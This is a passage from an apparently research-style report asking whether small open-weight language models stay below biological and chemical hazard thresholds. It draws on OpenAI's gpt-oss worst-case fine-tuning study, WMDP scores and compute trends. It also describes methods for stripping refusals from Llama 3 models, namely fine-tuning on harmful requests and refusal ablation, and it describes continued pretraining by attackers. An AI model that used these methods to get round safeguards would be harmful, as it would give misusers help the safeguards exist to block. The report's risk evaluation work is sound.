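The safeguards in the frameworks also assume a closed model. When a model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold, the company's response includes classifiers that screen conversations, access controls for trusted users, constant searches for ways around these measures, and security against theft of the weights. None of these works once the weights are public. A fully open project can keep a model above the threshold private, or avoid reaching the threshold by keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start. Google's framework also leaves room for releasing the weights anyway if the company judges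 that the benefits outweigh the risks. A non-profit whose purpose is open research might well make that judgement, but this is a different argument from claiming that the model is too weak to be hazardous.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested something close to premise 3 before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI studied how dangerous a determined attacker could make the larger model. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and more than a million dollars' worth of computing time, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they fine-tuned a copy of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and did not release it.

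They compared it with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. To assess marginal risk, they compared it with the strong open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The altered model scored below o3 overall. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, it matched o3 approximately on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. It was generally the best open model in biology, but often by a small margin, and on most tests some open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as released. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models, and this finding contributed to its decision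 to release the model. The team hadn't fine-tuned the other open models in the same way, so it probably underestimated them and, if anything, overestimated what gpt-oss would add.

Testing only the released model can miss hazardous capabilities. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered copy scored above the approximate baseline for human experts. This matters less for projects that publish base models, which don't refuse, but it matters for anyone who cites a chat version's refusal rate as evidence of safety. Wallace and colleagues note that developers of recent open-weight models had done this.

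The same test shows the limits of written questions. The altered model explained biology very well in text, but it remained well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training aimed at that weakness.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. In cybersecurity, where the original model hadn't refused and browsing rarely helped, the extra training made little difference. All versions scored below o3, and none completed any of the more realistic simulated attacks without hints. Many failures came from general weaknesses, with the model managing its time badly, misusing its tools, or abandoning working approaches too early.

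These results have mixed implications for small models. A browser can supply facts that a small model has no room to store, which weakens any safety argument based on what the model knows. But a model has to be fairly competent to search well, judge what it finds and keep to a plan, and a 3B model is likely to fail in the same general ways more often. It would be useful to know which effect is stronger at 7B or 32B. OpenAI also released a mid-size version of gpt-oss with about 20 billion parameters, but the team concentrated on the larger one.

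The study is still the best support so far for the size argument. The name gpt-oss-120b indicates about 120 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as the largest OLMo model. If OpenAI's own specialists couldn't make it more capable than o3, which OpenAI rated below High, the same effort should leave a weaker model below High too. But this inference works only for models that are weaker on the relevant tests, and a later 32B model may not be. It also depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly, and the margin is small because the altered model matched o3 on the outside tests.

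Wallace and colleagues also say that a better effort might have gone further, because their specialist training data was fairly small and their tools were basic. They suggest that many harmful capabilities depend more on world knowledge than on reasoning, so an attacker might gain more by continuing pretraining on the kind of documents that OpenAI had filtered out. This would be easier with a fully open model than with gpt-oss, because the attacker would have the original training code, the data mix and checkpoints from the middle of the run, and could resume pretraining much as the developers would.

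They write that if capabilities keep growing at a similar pace, "even small-scale open-source models" may reach the High threshold. They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to existing open models, because a series of small additions could together take open models past the threshold.

### How rarely developers test open models this way

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a 2026 RAND publication, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practices were mostly made for closed models and miss the risks specific to open models. They propose practices suited to open weights and review 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of the first four practices, and most met none of the four.

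SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 both came out in that period. The overall count doesn't show how either project did, and a family with tiny models arguably needs less testing than one at the frontier. Still, the count suggests that most claims that open models are safe to release, whatever their size, aren't based on tests that could disprove them.

Cost is one likely reason. A non-profit that spends a few million dollars on training a 32B model can't easily spend another million on simulating an attacker. But in OpenAI's study, most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and using a browser, and a fully open project already has a base model that doesn't refuse. Giving that model a browser and a set of biology tests would leave out the most sophisticated attacks, but it would test premise 3 for a small fraction of the training budget. A project could do this on one model before deciding what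 to leave in the next one's training corpus.

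## What small and mid-size models score on hazardous-knowledge tests

Premise 2 of the size argument is that models of this size are below the hazardous capability threshold. The easiest way to test it is to ask the models questions about hazardous subjects, and the WMDP benchmark is convenient because it is public and a program can mark the answers. On its biology part, most open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters score between 64 and 72 percent, where blind guessing would give 25. Scores this high don't disprove the premise, because a model can get many of the questions right without knowing the biology. The much larger gpt-oss-120b scores 86 percent, yet OpenAI's specialists couldn't make it more capable than a model rated below High.

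### How experts wrote WMDP

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 3,668 questions, each with four possible answers, that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants started from threat models, which set out the steps an attacker would have to go through, and then wrote questions that might come up during those steps. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

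The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions. Its threat model runs from planning an attack, through repeated rounds of designing, building and testing a pathogen, to releasing it. The test focuses on agents that could cause a pandemic, such as influenza and smallpox, because its writers expected most of the new risk from biotechnology to come from these. Its six categories include dual-use virology (228 questions) and research on making pathogens more transmissible or virulent (233).

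The chemistry part is the smallest, with 408 questions covering the steps an attacker would take, from obtaining ingredients to using the weapon. Almost a third of these questions test general knowledge about the substances involved. The cyber part has 1,987 questions, many of which ask the model to interpret code or network traffic. Cyber questions make up more than half of WMDP, so an average over all three parts is a poor measure of biology knowledge. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, scored 63.7 percent in biology, 45.8 percent in chemistry and 44.0 percent in cybersecurity.

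The number of questions has also changed, so the earliest scores may not be comparable to later ones. The first release had 4,157 questions, according to *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety web page that announced the test.

### Why the questions are only proxies

Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest contains textbook facts, such as what mitochondria do, and the highest contains instructions for making a weapon. WMDP's questions come from the middle level, because Li and colleagues expect that a model that could supply the instructions would probably also know the science around them. A question may concern earlier research that a weapon-maker would build on, a neighbouring topic in chemistry, or one component of a cyberattack.

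The team dropped every question that an expert flagged as sensitive, to keep dangerous details out of a public test. Two more experts then reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped the team check the set against US export controls. Li and colleagues write that some of the biology topics are mainly things a low-skilled person could readily find online. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on protecting models against harmful fine-tuning, describes a significant portion of WMDP as benign specialist knowledge. One example is a question about the advantages of a certain method of comparing DNA sequences when screening orders for synthetic DNA, which someone who works on preventing attacks would also need to know.

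A high score therefore can't establish uplift. If the answer to a question is easy to find online, a model that supplies it saves the user some time at most.

One result does support WMDP as a proxy. The team had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and used them as a private test. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the team altered it to suppress hazardous knowledge. But this is only one model, and a score on 122 questions has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. The private questions also came from the same writing process, so a trick that works on the public questions would probably work on them too.

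Li and colleagues also respond to the objection that knowledge isn't what holds attackers back, because equipment and materials are harder to get. They reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make equipment and materials easier to get, that some knowledge helps people get around the other obstacles, and that someone who knows about more dangerous agents could do more harm if they succeeded. These are good reasons to measure knowledge, but they don't show how much knowledge is enough, which premise 2 depends on.

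### Scores from 4 to 8 billion parameters

O'Brien and colleagues tested six open models on WMDP-Bio and compared them with an unfiltered model they had trained themselves. That model has 6.9 billion parameters and uses Pythia's architecture, but it was trained on different text from the Pythia models. The team trained it only until it reached about 50 percent on WMDP-Bio and spent the rest of the budget on filtering experiments, so better-trained models of its size can score higher.

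The team scored each model in three ways. The first used all 1,273 questions in the ordinary format, in which the model is given the question and four options and picks a letter. The second used only the 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. For the third, the team measured the probability the model gave each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it the options side by side. They adjusted these probabilities for length and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. This works for 1,076 of the questions (it can't work for a question whose answer is "all of the above").

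| Model | All questions (%) | Not guessable from the options (%) | Options hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered 6.9B | 52.79 | 43.20 | 36.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.04 | 52.42 | 36.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.86 | 53.69 | 38.10 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.32 | 58.29 | 42.94 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 66.38 | 56.45 | 45.35 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.60 | 61.41 | 49.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43 | 64.63 | 46.28 |

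Every model scores much lower with the answer options hidden (last column) than on the full question set (first column), and the ranking changes too. Gemma 3 4B leads the unfiltered 6.9B model by 8 points on the full set, but the two are level when the options are hidden. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ranks first on the full set but second to Tulu 3 with the options hidden. The usual WMDP score evidently reflects, in part, skill at comparing options.

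Unlike the first OLMo, OLMo 2 7B answers multiple-choice questions about as well before instruction tuning as after it, which makes its base score easier to interpret.

### Correcting OLMo 2 7B's score for guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to some fraction k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With four options, it gets a quarter of its guesses right, so its score as a percentage is

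score = 100k + 25(1 − k) = 25 + 75k.

Solving for k gives

k = (score − 25) / 75.

For OLMo 2 7B on all questions, this is (67.32 − 25) / 75, or 56 percent. The same calculation gives 44 percent on the questions that models couldn't guess from the options, and 24 percent with the options hidden. So a model that gets two thirds of WMDP-Bio right appears to know between about a quarter and just over half of the material, depending on the format.

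The formula assumes that the model guesses blindly, but on WMDP-Bio a model can guess better by using the length of the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with the roughly 25 percent expected if length were unrelated to correctness. This is probably because question writers add details and qualifications to the correct answer so that nobody can dispute it, and put less work into the wrong ones. For example, one WMDP question asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate. The correct option describes both of the enzyme's functions and the type of genome it works on, while each wrong option is a shorter statement about a single function.

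By the formula, always picking the longest option would count as knowing 28 percent of the material, even though it requires no biology. A fairer correction would assume that a model picks the longest option whenever it doesn't know the answer. If that rule is also right 46 percent of the time on those questions, OLMo 2 7B's score of 67.32 percent corresponds to knowing (67.32 − 46) / 54, or about 39 percent, of the material. Nobody has shown that OLMo 2 uses this rule, so the figure only illustrates how much the result depends on how the model guesses.

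Models that see only the answer options can do better than the longest-answer rule. O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the options without the questions, and Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.67 percent of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38 percent and OLMo 2 32B 50.12 percent. All three were right on the same 405 questions, about 32 percent of the test. Luck can't explain this, because three models guessing at random would all be right on only about 20. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation, at least for Llama 3.3, because its developer says its training data ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024. Newer models may well have seen the questions, which anyone can check for a fully open model by searching its training corpus.

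The 405 questions that the team removed still test some real knowledge, however, even though models can also answer them with tricks. A model with knowledge of virology can sometimes use it to infer the question from the options, or to identify the only one of the four statements that is true of any virus. The 44 percent score may therefore be too low for the test as a whole. Hiding the options can also understate a model's knowledge, because the model may be more likely to produce a different wording of the correct answer. I would trust the middle column most for comparing models, and neither of the other two by itself.

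### Larger models and the chemistry questions

Other studies report scores for larger models, mostly in the ordinary format. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model (CWM), an open coding model, with three other open models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested the Llama 3 family across its full range of sizes.

| Model | Biology (%) | Chemistry (%) | Reported by |
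|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | about 55 | – | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 45.8 | Li and colleagues |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 | 55.2 | Li and colleagues |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 58.6 | Li and colleagues |
| CWM | 78.1 | 64.6 | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| GPT-4 | 82.2 | 64.7 | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 65.9 | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| Llama 3 405B | about 85 | – | Dombrowski and colleagues |
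| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 73.3 | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 76.5 | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |

The studies may have prompted the models in different ways, so differences of a few points between studies mean little. Scores within a single study are also imprecise. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives margins of error of about 2 points for biology and more than 4 for chemistry, which has far fewer questions.

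The top biology scores are close together. The best open models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) score only about 4 points higher than GPT-4, the strongest model that Li and colleagues tested in 2024. The chemistry questions still separate models better. Chemistry scores in the 2026 report range from 58.6 percent to 78.2 percent, with GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 at the top and Kimi K3 just behind them.

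The same report describes the Beam model's chemistry score of 62.4 percent as a sign of "limited WMDP-related capabilities". After correcting for blind guessing, that score means the model knows about half the material. The uncorrected score is only 2 points below GPT-4's. The model's capabilities may be limited compared with GLM-5.3's, but that only shows how the two models rank. There is no agreed score below which a model counts as safe, so a developer can call almost any result low by comparing it with a stronger model.

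### Llama 3 with its refusals removed

WMDP measures what a model knows, but an attacker also needs the model to answer. Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tried to measure both. They removed refusals from Llama 3 chat models of five sizes, from 1 to 405 billion parameters. One method was to fine-tune a model on just 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Another, refusal ablation, needs no training. It finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, then edits the weights so the model can no longer produce that pattern.

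Removing the refusals hardly changed the WMDP-Bio scores. This is expected because WMDP questions are mostly innocuous, and the team counted the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model would otherwise have refused.

To measure willingness, the team used a language model to write 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons and had an automated grader judge whether each model complied. Most of the original models complied less than 5 percent of the time, and the altered ones up to 95 percent. The team multiplied the compliance rate by the WMDP-Bio score to roughly measure "effective dangerous capabilities". By this measure, the difference between the original and altered models grew with model size. The Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

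This measure makes small models look more dangerous than they are because it gives credit for guessing. A model that complied with every request and answered at random would score 0.25. If the 1B and 405B Llama models both complied with 95 percent of requests, they would score about 0.52 and 0.81, so the small model would seem almost two thirds as dangerous as the large one. Correcting for blind guessing lowers the scores to 0.38 and 0.76, which makes the small model's score half the large one's. Even 0.38 is probably too high. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that they measured willingness on dangerous questions but accuracy on benign ones, so the product of the two is too high if models are less accurate on dangerous questions.

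Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, with larger drops in the smaller models. This slightly supports premise 3, since it suggests that small models lose more capability when an attacker fine-tunes them to cooperate. But refusal ablation left answer quality about the same, so a competent attacker can avoid most of the damage, and someone who starts from a fully open base model needs neither method.

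### Estimates for Pythia, SmolLM and the 32B OLMo models

Full WMDP-Bio scores for Pythia, SmolLM2, SmolLM3 and the two 32B OLMo models are hard to find. The Pythia paper came out almost a year before the test, so it couldn't have included any. Scores from models of similar size or general ability still allow rough estimates.

WMDP-Bio scores rise closely with MMLU scores, so general ability is a useful guide to how a model will do on WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 45 percent on MMLU and 53 percent on WMDP-Bio. Zephyr-7B scored 58 and 64, Yi-34B 73 and 75, and GPT-4 83 and 82. These are only four models, but they cover most of the range of scores. The relationship also makes sense if WMDP-Bio is largely a test of academic biology.

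Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, so all the Pythia models probably score near 25 percent on WMDP-Bio in the ordinary multiple-choice format. Biderman and colleagues also tested partly trained Pythia models on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and the 1B model got 22.9 percent, which is no better than guessing. A model that can't answer school science questions is unlikely to be much help with virology. The multiple-choice format may partly explain the larger Pythia models' low scores, so hiding the options would be a better test. We can't infer Pythia's score from the 53 percent for the 6.9B model with Pythia's architecture, because models of the same size can score very differently when trained on different text.

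SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, is between Llama 3 1B and Gemma 3 4B in size. Llama 3 1B scores about 55 percent on WMDP, and Gemma 3 4B scores 61 to 64. If SmolLM3 resembles them in general ability, it should score around 60. The 1.7B version of SmolLM2 may score in the fifties, and the two smaller versions could be close to chance. These estimates could be several points off in either direction, because Hugging Face selected the models' web training text for educational value and WMDP resembles an exam.

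O'Brien and colleagues' study gives only one WMDP-Bio result for OLMo 2 32B, the 50.12 percent it scored without seeing the questions. Its score with the questions included is presumably much higher. OLMo 2 7B's 67 percent is a reasonable lower bound, because a bigger model from the same family should know at least as much, and Yi-34B suggests a figure around 75 percent. As far as anyone knows, the OLMo 2 team didn't tune its models for the test, but that shouldn't lower the score much, because *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the models' improvements largely carried over to tests the team never used for development decisions.

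Olmo 3 32B probably scores somewhat higher. Ettinger and colleagues report clear improvements over OLMo 2 on science, maths and code tests, and attribute them mostly to extra science and maths text in pretraining and mid-training. I guess it would score between 75 and 80 percent, close to CWM. Ai2 could easily replace this guess with a measured score, because WMDP is free and running a few thousand short questions through a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train it.

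### Harder tests

O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP-Bio doesn't test some abilities that real biological misuse might require, such as interpreting images and using tools over many steps. They cite harder tests, for example the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), which is also multiple-choice but has questions that combine text with images. LAB-Bench is another option, but it covers practical skills for biological research in general, so it is less specific to pathogens.

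The models in this report (Pythia, SmolLM and OLMo) process only text, so a wrong answer to a question about a photograph could mean either that the model lacks the relevant virology knowledge or that it can't process the image. A fair comparison would use only the questions that can be answered without images. An attacker could describe an image in words, but a novice may not know which details matter.

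Harder tests are most useful for models that already do well on WMDP-Bio. If a 32B model scored 78 percent on WMDP-Bio but no better than chance on practical virology problems, it would be reasonable to conclude that the model has learned a lot of biology but can't apply it in the laboratory. That would be better evidence for premise 2 than any WMDP score in the seventies. If the model instead matched trained virologists, that would be a strong reason to stop relying on the size argument, though it wouldn't prove that the model helps a novice build anything.

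### What a WMDP score implies about a threshold

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse, but they don't say what counts as low. Always picking the longest answer gives 46 percent, and OLMo 2 32B gets 50 percent without seeing the questions, so a WMDP-Bio score of 50 percent or less is no evidence of hazardous knowledge. A model with such a score might still have some, because it could know some answers and be bad at guessing the rest. A project that wants to use a low score to support premise 2 should also report the result with the answer options hidden.

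A model with a low score might do better if the user supplies the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from abstracts of biology papers and found that their unfiltered 6.9B model could answer them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. The questions were designed to be trivial for non-experts who had the abstract, so the model mostly just had to find the answer in a paragraph. Still, a low WMDP score doesn't measure what the model can do with a search tool.

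A high score doesn't show that a model has crossed a threshold. One reason, given by Li and colleagues, is that the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. gpt-oss-120b scores 86 percent on WMDP-Bio, but if OpenAI's worst-case study is right, it stays below the High threshold even after fine-tuning. The laboratory trial with novices is also consistent with a gap between test scores and hazardous capability.

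OLMo 2 7B scores 67 percent, 19 points below gpt-oss-120b. A model that far behind seems very likely to be below High also, so the scores support premise 2 for models of 7 billion parameters or less. This support depends on the comparison, since the 67 percent alone might reasonably worry a reader.

The case for the 32B models is weaker. If Olmo 3 32B scores between 75 and 80 percent, it is 6 to 11 points below gpt-oss-120b. That gap is meaningful, but GPT-4 is only 4 points below gpt-oss-120b, and it dates from 2023, before models could work through long problems step by step as gpt-oss does. Small differences in WMDP-Bio scores near the top of the scale can therefore hide large differences in what models can do. If a future 32B model scored 85 percent, we couldn't tell from that score whether it was no more dangerous than GPT-4 or close to High.

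## The growth to 32 billion parameters, and how well size predicts hazard

Premise 4 of the size argument is a forecast that a project's next model will also stay below the hazardous capability threshold, or that the project will notice in time that it won't. Models of the same size differ too much in ability for parameter count to support this forecast. A fully open 7B model from September 2026 outscores Ai2's 32B model from December 2025 on graduate-level science questions, although the two took about the same amount of computation to train.

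### From Pythia 12B to Olmo 3 32B

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training a model. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it. This gives the usual estimate:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Pythia 12B trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion, or about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. Olmo 3 32B trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in the main pretraining stage, which took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute therefore rose roughly 50-fold in under three years. Parameters account for only a factor of 2.7 in that increase, and tokens for a factor of 18.

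Other groups have built larger fully open models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Abu Dhabi's Institute of Foundation Models, describes six fully open models from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The day after the release, Cornelißen (2026) noted in *K2 Horizon* that the promised training data was still missing, but the November technical report lists 21.6 terabytes of it as public. Apertus, from Switzerland, is another fully open family.

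The table compares these models on MMLU and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics where random guessing scores 25 percent.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | April 2023 | 12B | 0.3 | 2.2 × 10²² | about 25 | – |
| OLMo 7B | February 2024 | 7B | about 2.5 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 28 | – |
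| OLMo 2 32B | March 2025 | 32B | up to 6 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 77.1 | 36.4 |
| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | 3B | about 11 | 2.0 × 10²³ | – | 41.7 |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70B | 15 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 70.2 | 27.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | December 2025 | 32B | 5.5 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 86.4 | 57.5 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | September 2026 | 0.9B | 5.6 | 3.0 × 10²² | 44.4 | 27.8 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | September 2026 | 3.7B | 23.8 | 5.4 × 10²³ | 80.7 | 68.9 |
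| K2-Horizon 7B | September 2026 | 7B | 23.8 | 9.9 × 10²³ | 83.3 | 75.6 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | September 2026 | 32B | 23.8 | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 88.1 | 82.8 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | September 2026 | 375B (23.6B active) | 17.0 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 89.5 | 87.3 |

Ettinger and colleagues tested OLMo 2, Apertus and Olmo 3 in the same set-up, so those scores are comparable. The K2 Team tested its own models and used GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. Its MMLU scores, and the 0.9B model's GPQA score, are from before post-training. Differences of a few points between the two groups therefore mean little.

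SmolLM3 has a quarter of Pythia 12B's parameters but took about nine times as much compute to train. K2-Horizon 0.9B, which is meant for phones, took slightly more compute than Pythia 12B. A small model needs less memory, but that doesn't necessarily mean it was trained with less compute.

### The legal lines at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including with adversarial methods), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Free and open-source models above the threshold also lose their exemptions from some documentation duties. The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold the same way on other grounds.

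California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish a transparency report when they release a new one and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

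Olmo 3 32B used about a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of California's. A 32B model would have to train on about 52 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold, and on 520 trillion to reach California's. Apertus 70B comes closest to the EU threshold among the fully open models in the table, at a bit over 60 percent. So neither law is likely to require a project like Ai2's to test for hazardous capabilities soon, and a project that waited until testing was legally required would probably go through several generations of stronger models first.

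### Compute as a sign of hazard

Compute has some advantages as a warning sign. A developer knows the figure before training starts, when it has to decide what to leave in the corpus. Compute also reflects the number of training tokens, which a parameter count does not.

Size predicts hazard quite well when everything else is equal. The K2 Team trained its 3.7B, 7B and 32B models on the same 22-trillion-token corpus with the same recipe, which makes the comparison unusually clean. Their GPQA scores rise with size, from 68.9 to 75.6 to 82.8 percent. Ettinger and colleagues note that models trained with little compute tend to perform at chance on maths, code and multiple-choice tests. A developer can conclude without testing that a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP is very unlikely to help anyone with virology.

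But everything else is rarely equal. OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B have the same number of parameters and used nearly the same pretraining compute, but they score 36.4 and 57.5 percent on GPQA. Apertus 70B used almost six times as much compute as Olmo 3 and scored close to chance on the same test. K2-Horizon 375B scored higher than the 32B model in the same family, though it used about half as much compute because only 23.6 billion of its parameters are active for any token.

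Active parameters, the measure of size that *It's All Training* uses, don't solve the problem either. The K2 Team also trained a 36B model with about 4.7 billion active parameters on the same data as the dense 32B model. The 36B model would count as small by its active parameters, but the team found that it scored within a few points of the mid-size 32B model on every benchmark.

A more basic objection is that training compute doesn't reflect the subject matter of the training data. A regulator judging by compute alone could not distinguish a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on Python code from one trained with the same amount on PubMed Central. For a model this far below the frontier, the pathogen material in its training data probably matters more than another doubling of compute.

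Compute is therefore a reasonable way to rule out the weakest models and to decide which developers a law should cover. It is a poor way to decide whether to use filtering for a model trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP, because models trained with that much compute range from mediocre to quite strong.

### Two models of nearly the same size

OLMo 2 7B is nearly the same size as O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered 6.9B baseline, but it scored 14.5 points higher on WMDP-Bio.

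The baseline trained on about 550 billion tokens. Ai2 says it trained its 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models on up to 5 trillion, or up to about nine times as many. The extra training may not account for all of the 14.5-point difference, because the baseline and OLMo 2 7B differ in several other ways. They were trained on different text, and Ai2 designed its mid-training mix to raise scores on academic tests. The baseline also uses Pythia's older architecture, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately stopped its training early.

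Some of the gap is probably skill at multiple-choice tests, since it shrinks from 14.5 to 6.6 points when the answer options are hidden. After correction for blind guessing, OLMo 2 7B scores 56 percent and the baseline 37 percent in the ordinary format, compared with 24 and 15 percent with the options hidden. OLMo 2 7B's corrected score is about one and a half times the baseline's in both formats, which suggests that test-taking skill doesn't explain the whole gap.

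General science scores vary even more at this size. Ettinger and colleagues tested a dozen base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the science and maths part of MMLU. The fully open Gaperon 8B scored 43.1 percent, Apertus 8B 52.4, OLMo 2 7B 53.2, Olmo 3 7B 59.7 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B 76.7. A rule that treats all models of this size alike would group models whose scores differ by more than 33 points.

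### Where the extra ability comes from

The simplest source of improvement is more training tokens. Pythia 12B was trained on 25 tokens per parameter, Olmo 3 32B on about 170, and K2-Horizon 7B on about 3,400. Training a small model for this long uses compute inefficiently, because a larger model would learn more from the same amount. But a small model takes less compute to run, so developers who want people to use their models on laptops have a good reason to train one this way.

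Mid-training can improve a model's capabilities substantially with little compute. The K2 Team tested its 375B model after each of four mid-training stages. The model's GPQA score rose from 70.7 percent after stage 1 to 84.9 percent after stage 4, while its MMLU score barely changed. Stages 2 to 4 used 0.8 trillion tokens, about 5 percent of all the tokens the model had been trained on by then. The data in this phase shifted towards long documents, reasoning, code and records of AI agents at work, so the model probably improved mainly at applying knowledge from earlier training.

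Science text is harder to assess. The academic PDFs that Ettinger and colleagues collected for Olmo 3 include 22.3 million documents longer than 8,000 tokens, so the model could be trained on complete papers, including the methods. Scores on medical exam questions still fell between OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3 32B. They dropped from 62.2 to 53.8 percent on MedQA, which is based on licensing exams for doctors, and from 60.2 to 57.6 on MedMCQA, another medical test. Scores on the science and maths part of MMLU rose from 64.7 to 70.8.

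The fall is a reason to doubt the previous section's guess that Olmo 3 32B would score somewhat higher than OLMo 2 32B on WMDP-Bio. Olmo 3 might well score lower. Ai2 had worked hard on maths and code, and with the same number of parameters and a similar number of training tokens, the model may have retained fewer medical facts as a result. A newer and generally stronger model can therefore have less of the knowledge that a hazard filter targets, and only a direct test would show this.

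Distilled data is text written by another, usually stronger, model to train a new one. About 10 trillion of the tokens in the K2 Team's pretraining data are synthetic. To make some of them, the team had two open-weight models write solutions, with their reasoning, to about 250 million maths problems. Qwen 3 32B produced 800 billion tokens and gpt-oss-120b produced 424 billion.

Distillation lets a small project benefit from compute it did not pay for. The EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data towards a model's total, but even if a 32B model had written all 10 trillion tokens, that would add only about 0.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and K2-Horizon 32B would remain far below the threshold. The total excludes the much larger amount of compute used to train the model that wrote the text. Synthetic maths data does not teach virology, but the same method would work for biology.

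Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers, which greatly improves its maths. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.9 percent on the 2025 questions of AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, while Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 78.1 percent. New pretraining data also contributed, but it is very unlikely to explain the whole 77-point gain.

Reinforcement learning seems to help less with science questions than with math. After releasing Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 continued its reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, using about 12 percent as much GPU time as the main pretraining stage. The model's score on AIME 2025, a math test, rose from 72.5 to 78.1. Its score on GPQA, a science test, stayed close to the 58.1 percent that The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* reported for the earlier version. K2-Horizon 32B reached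 82.8 percent on GPQA without reinforcement learning. It learned to reason from examples, most of them written by other models.

### How fast the necessary size shrinks

Two estimates from 2024 give a rough idea of how quickly language models were becoming more efficient. *Densing Law of LLMs*, by Xiao and colleagues, found that the number of parameters open models needed for a given performance halved about every three months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Ho and colleagues, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Both estimates are now old, and most of the models behind them were not trained to reason.

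The fully open models in the table allow a crude update. Olmo 3 Think 32B scored 58 percent on GPQA in November 2025, and ten months later a K2-Horizon model with 3.7 billion parameters beat that score. The newer model is about 8.6 times smaller, so the size needed to match the score halved roughly every three months. On MMLU, OLMo 2 32B scored 77 percent in March 2025 and the same 3.7B model scored 81 percent eighteen months later, which suggests a halving about every six months. These figures could easily be off by a factor of two, because they come from only two pairs of models and the test set-ups differed.

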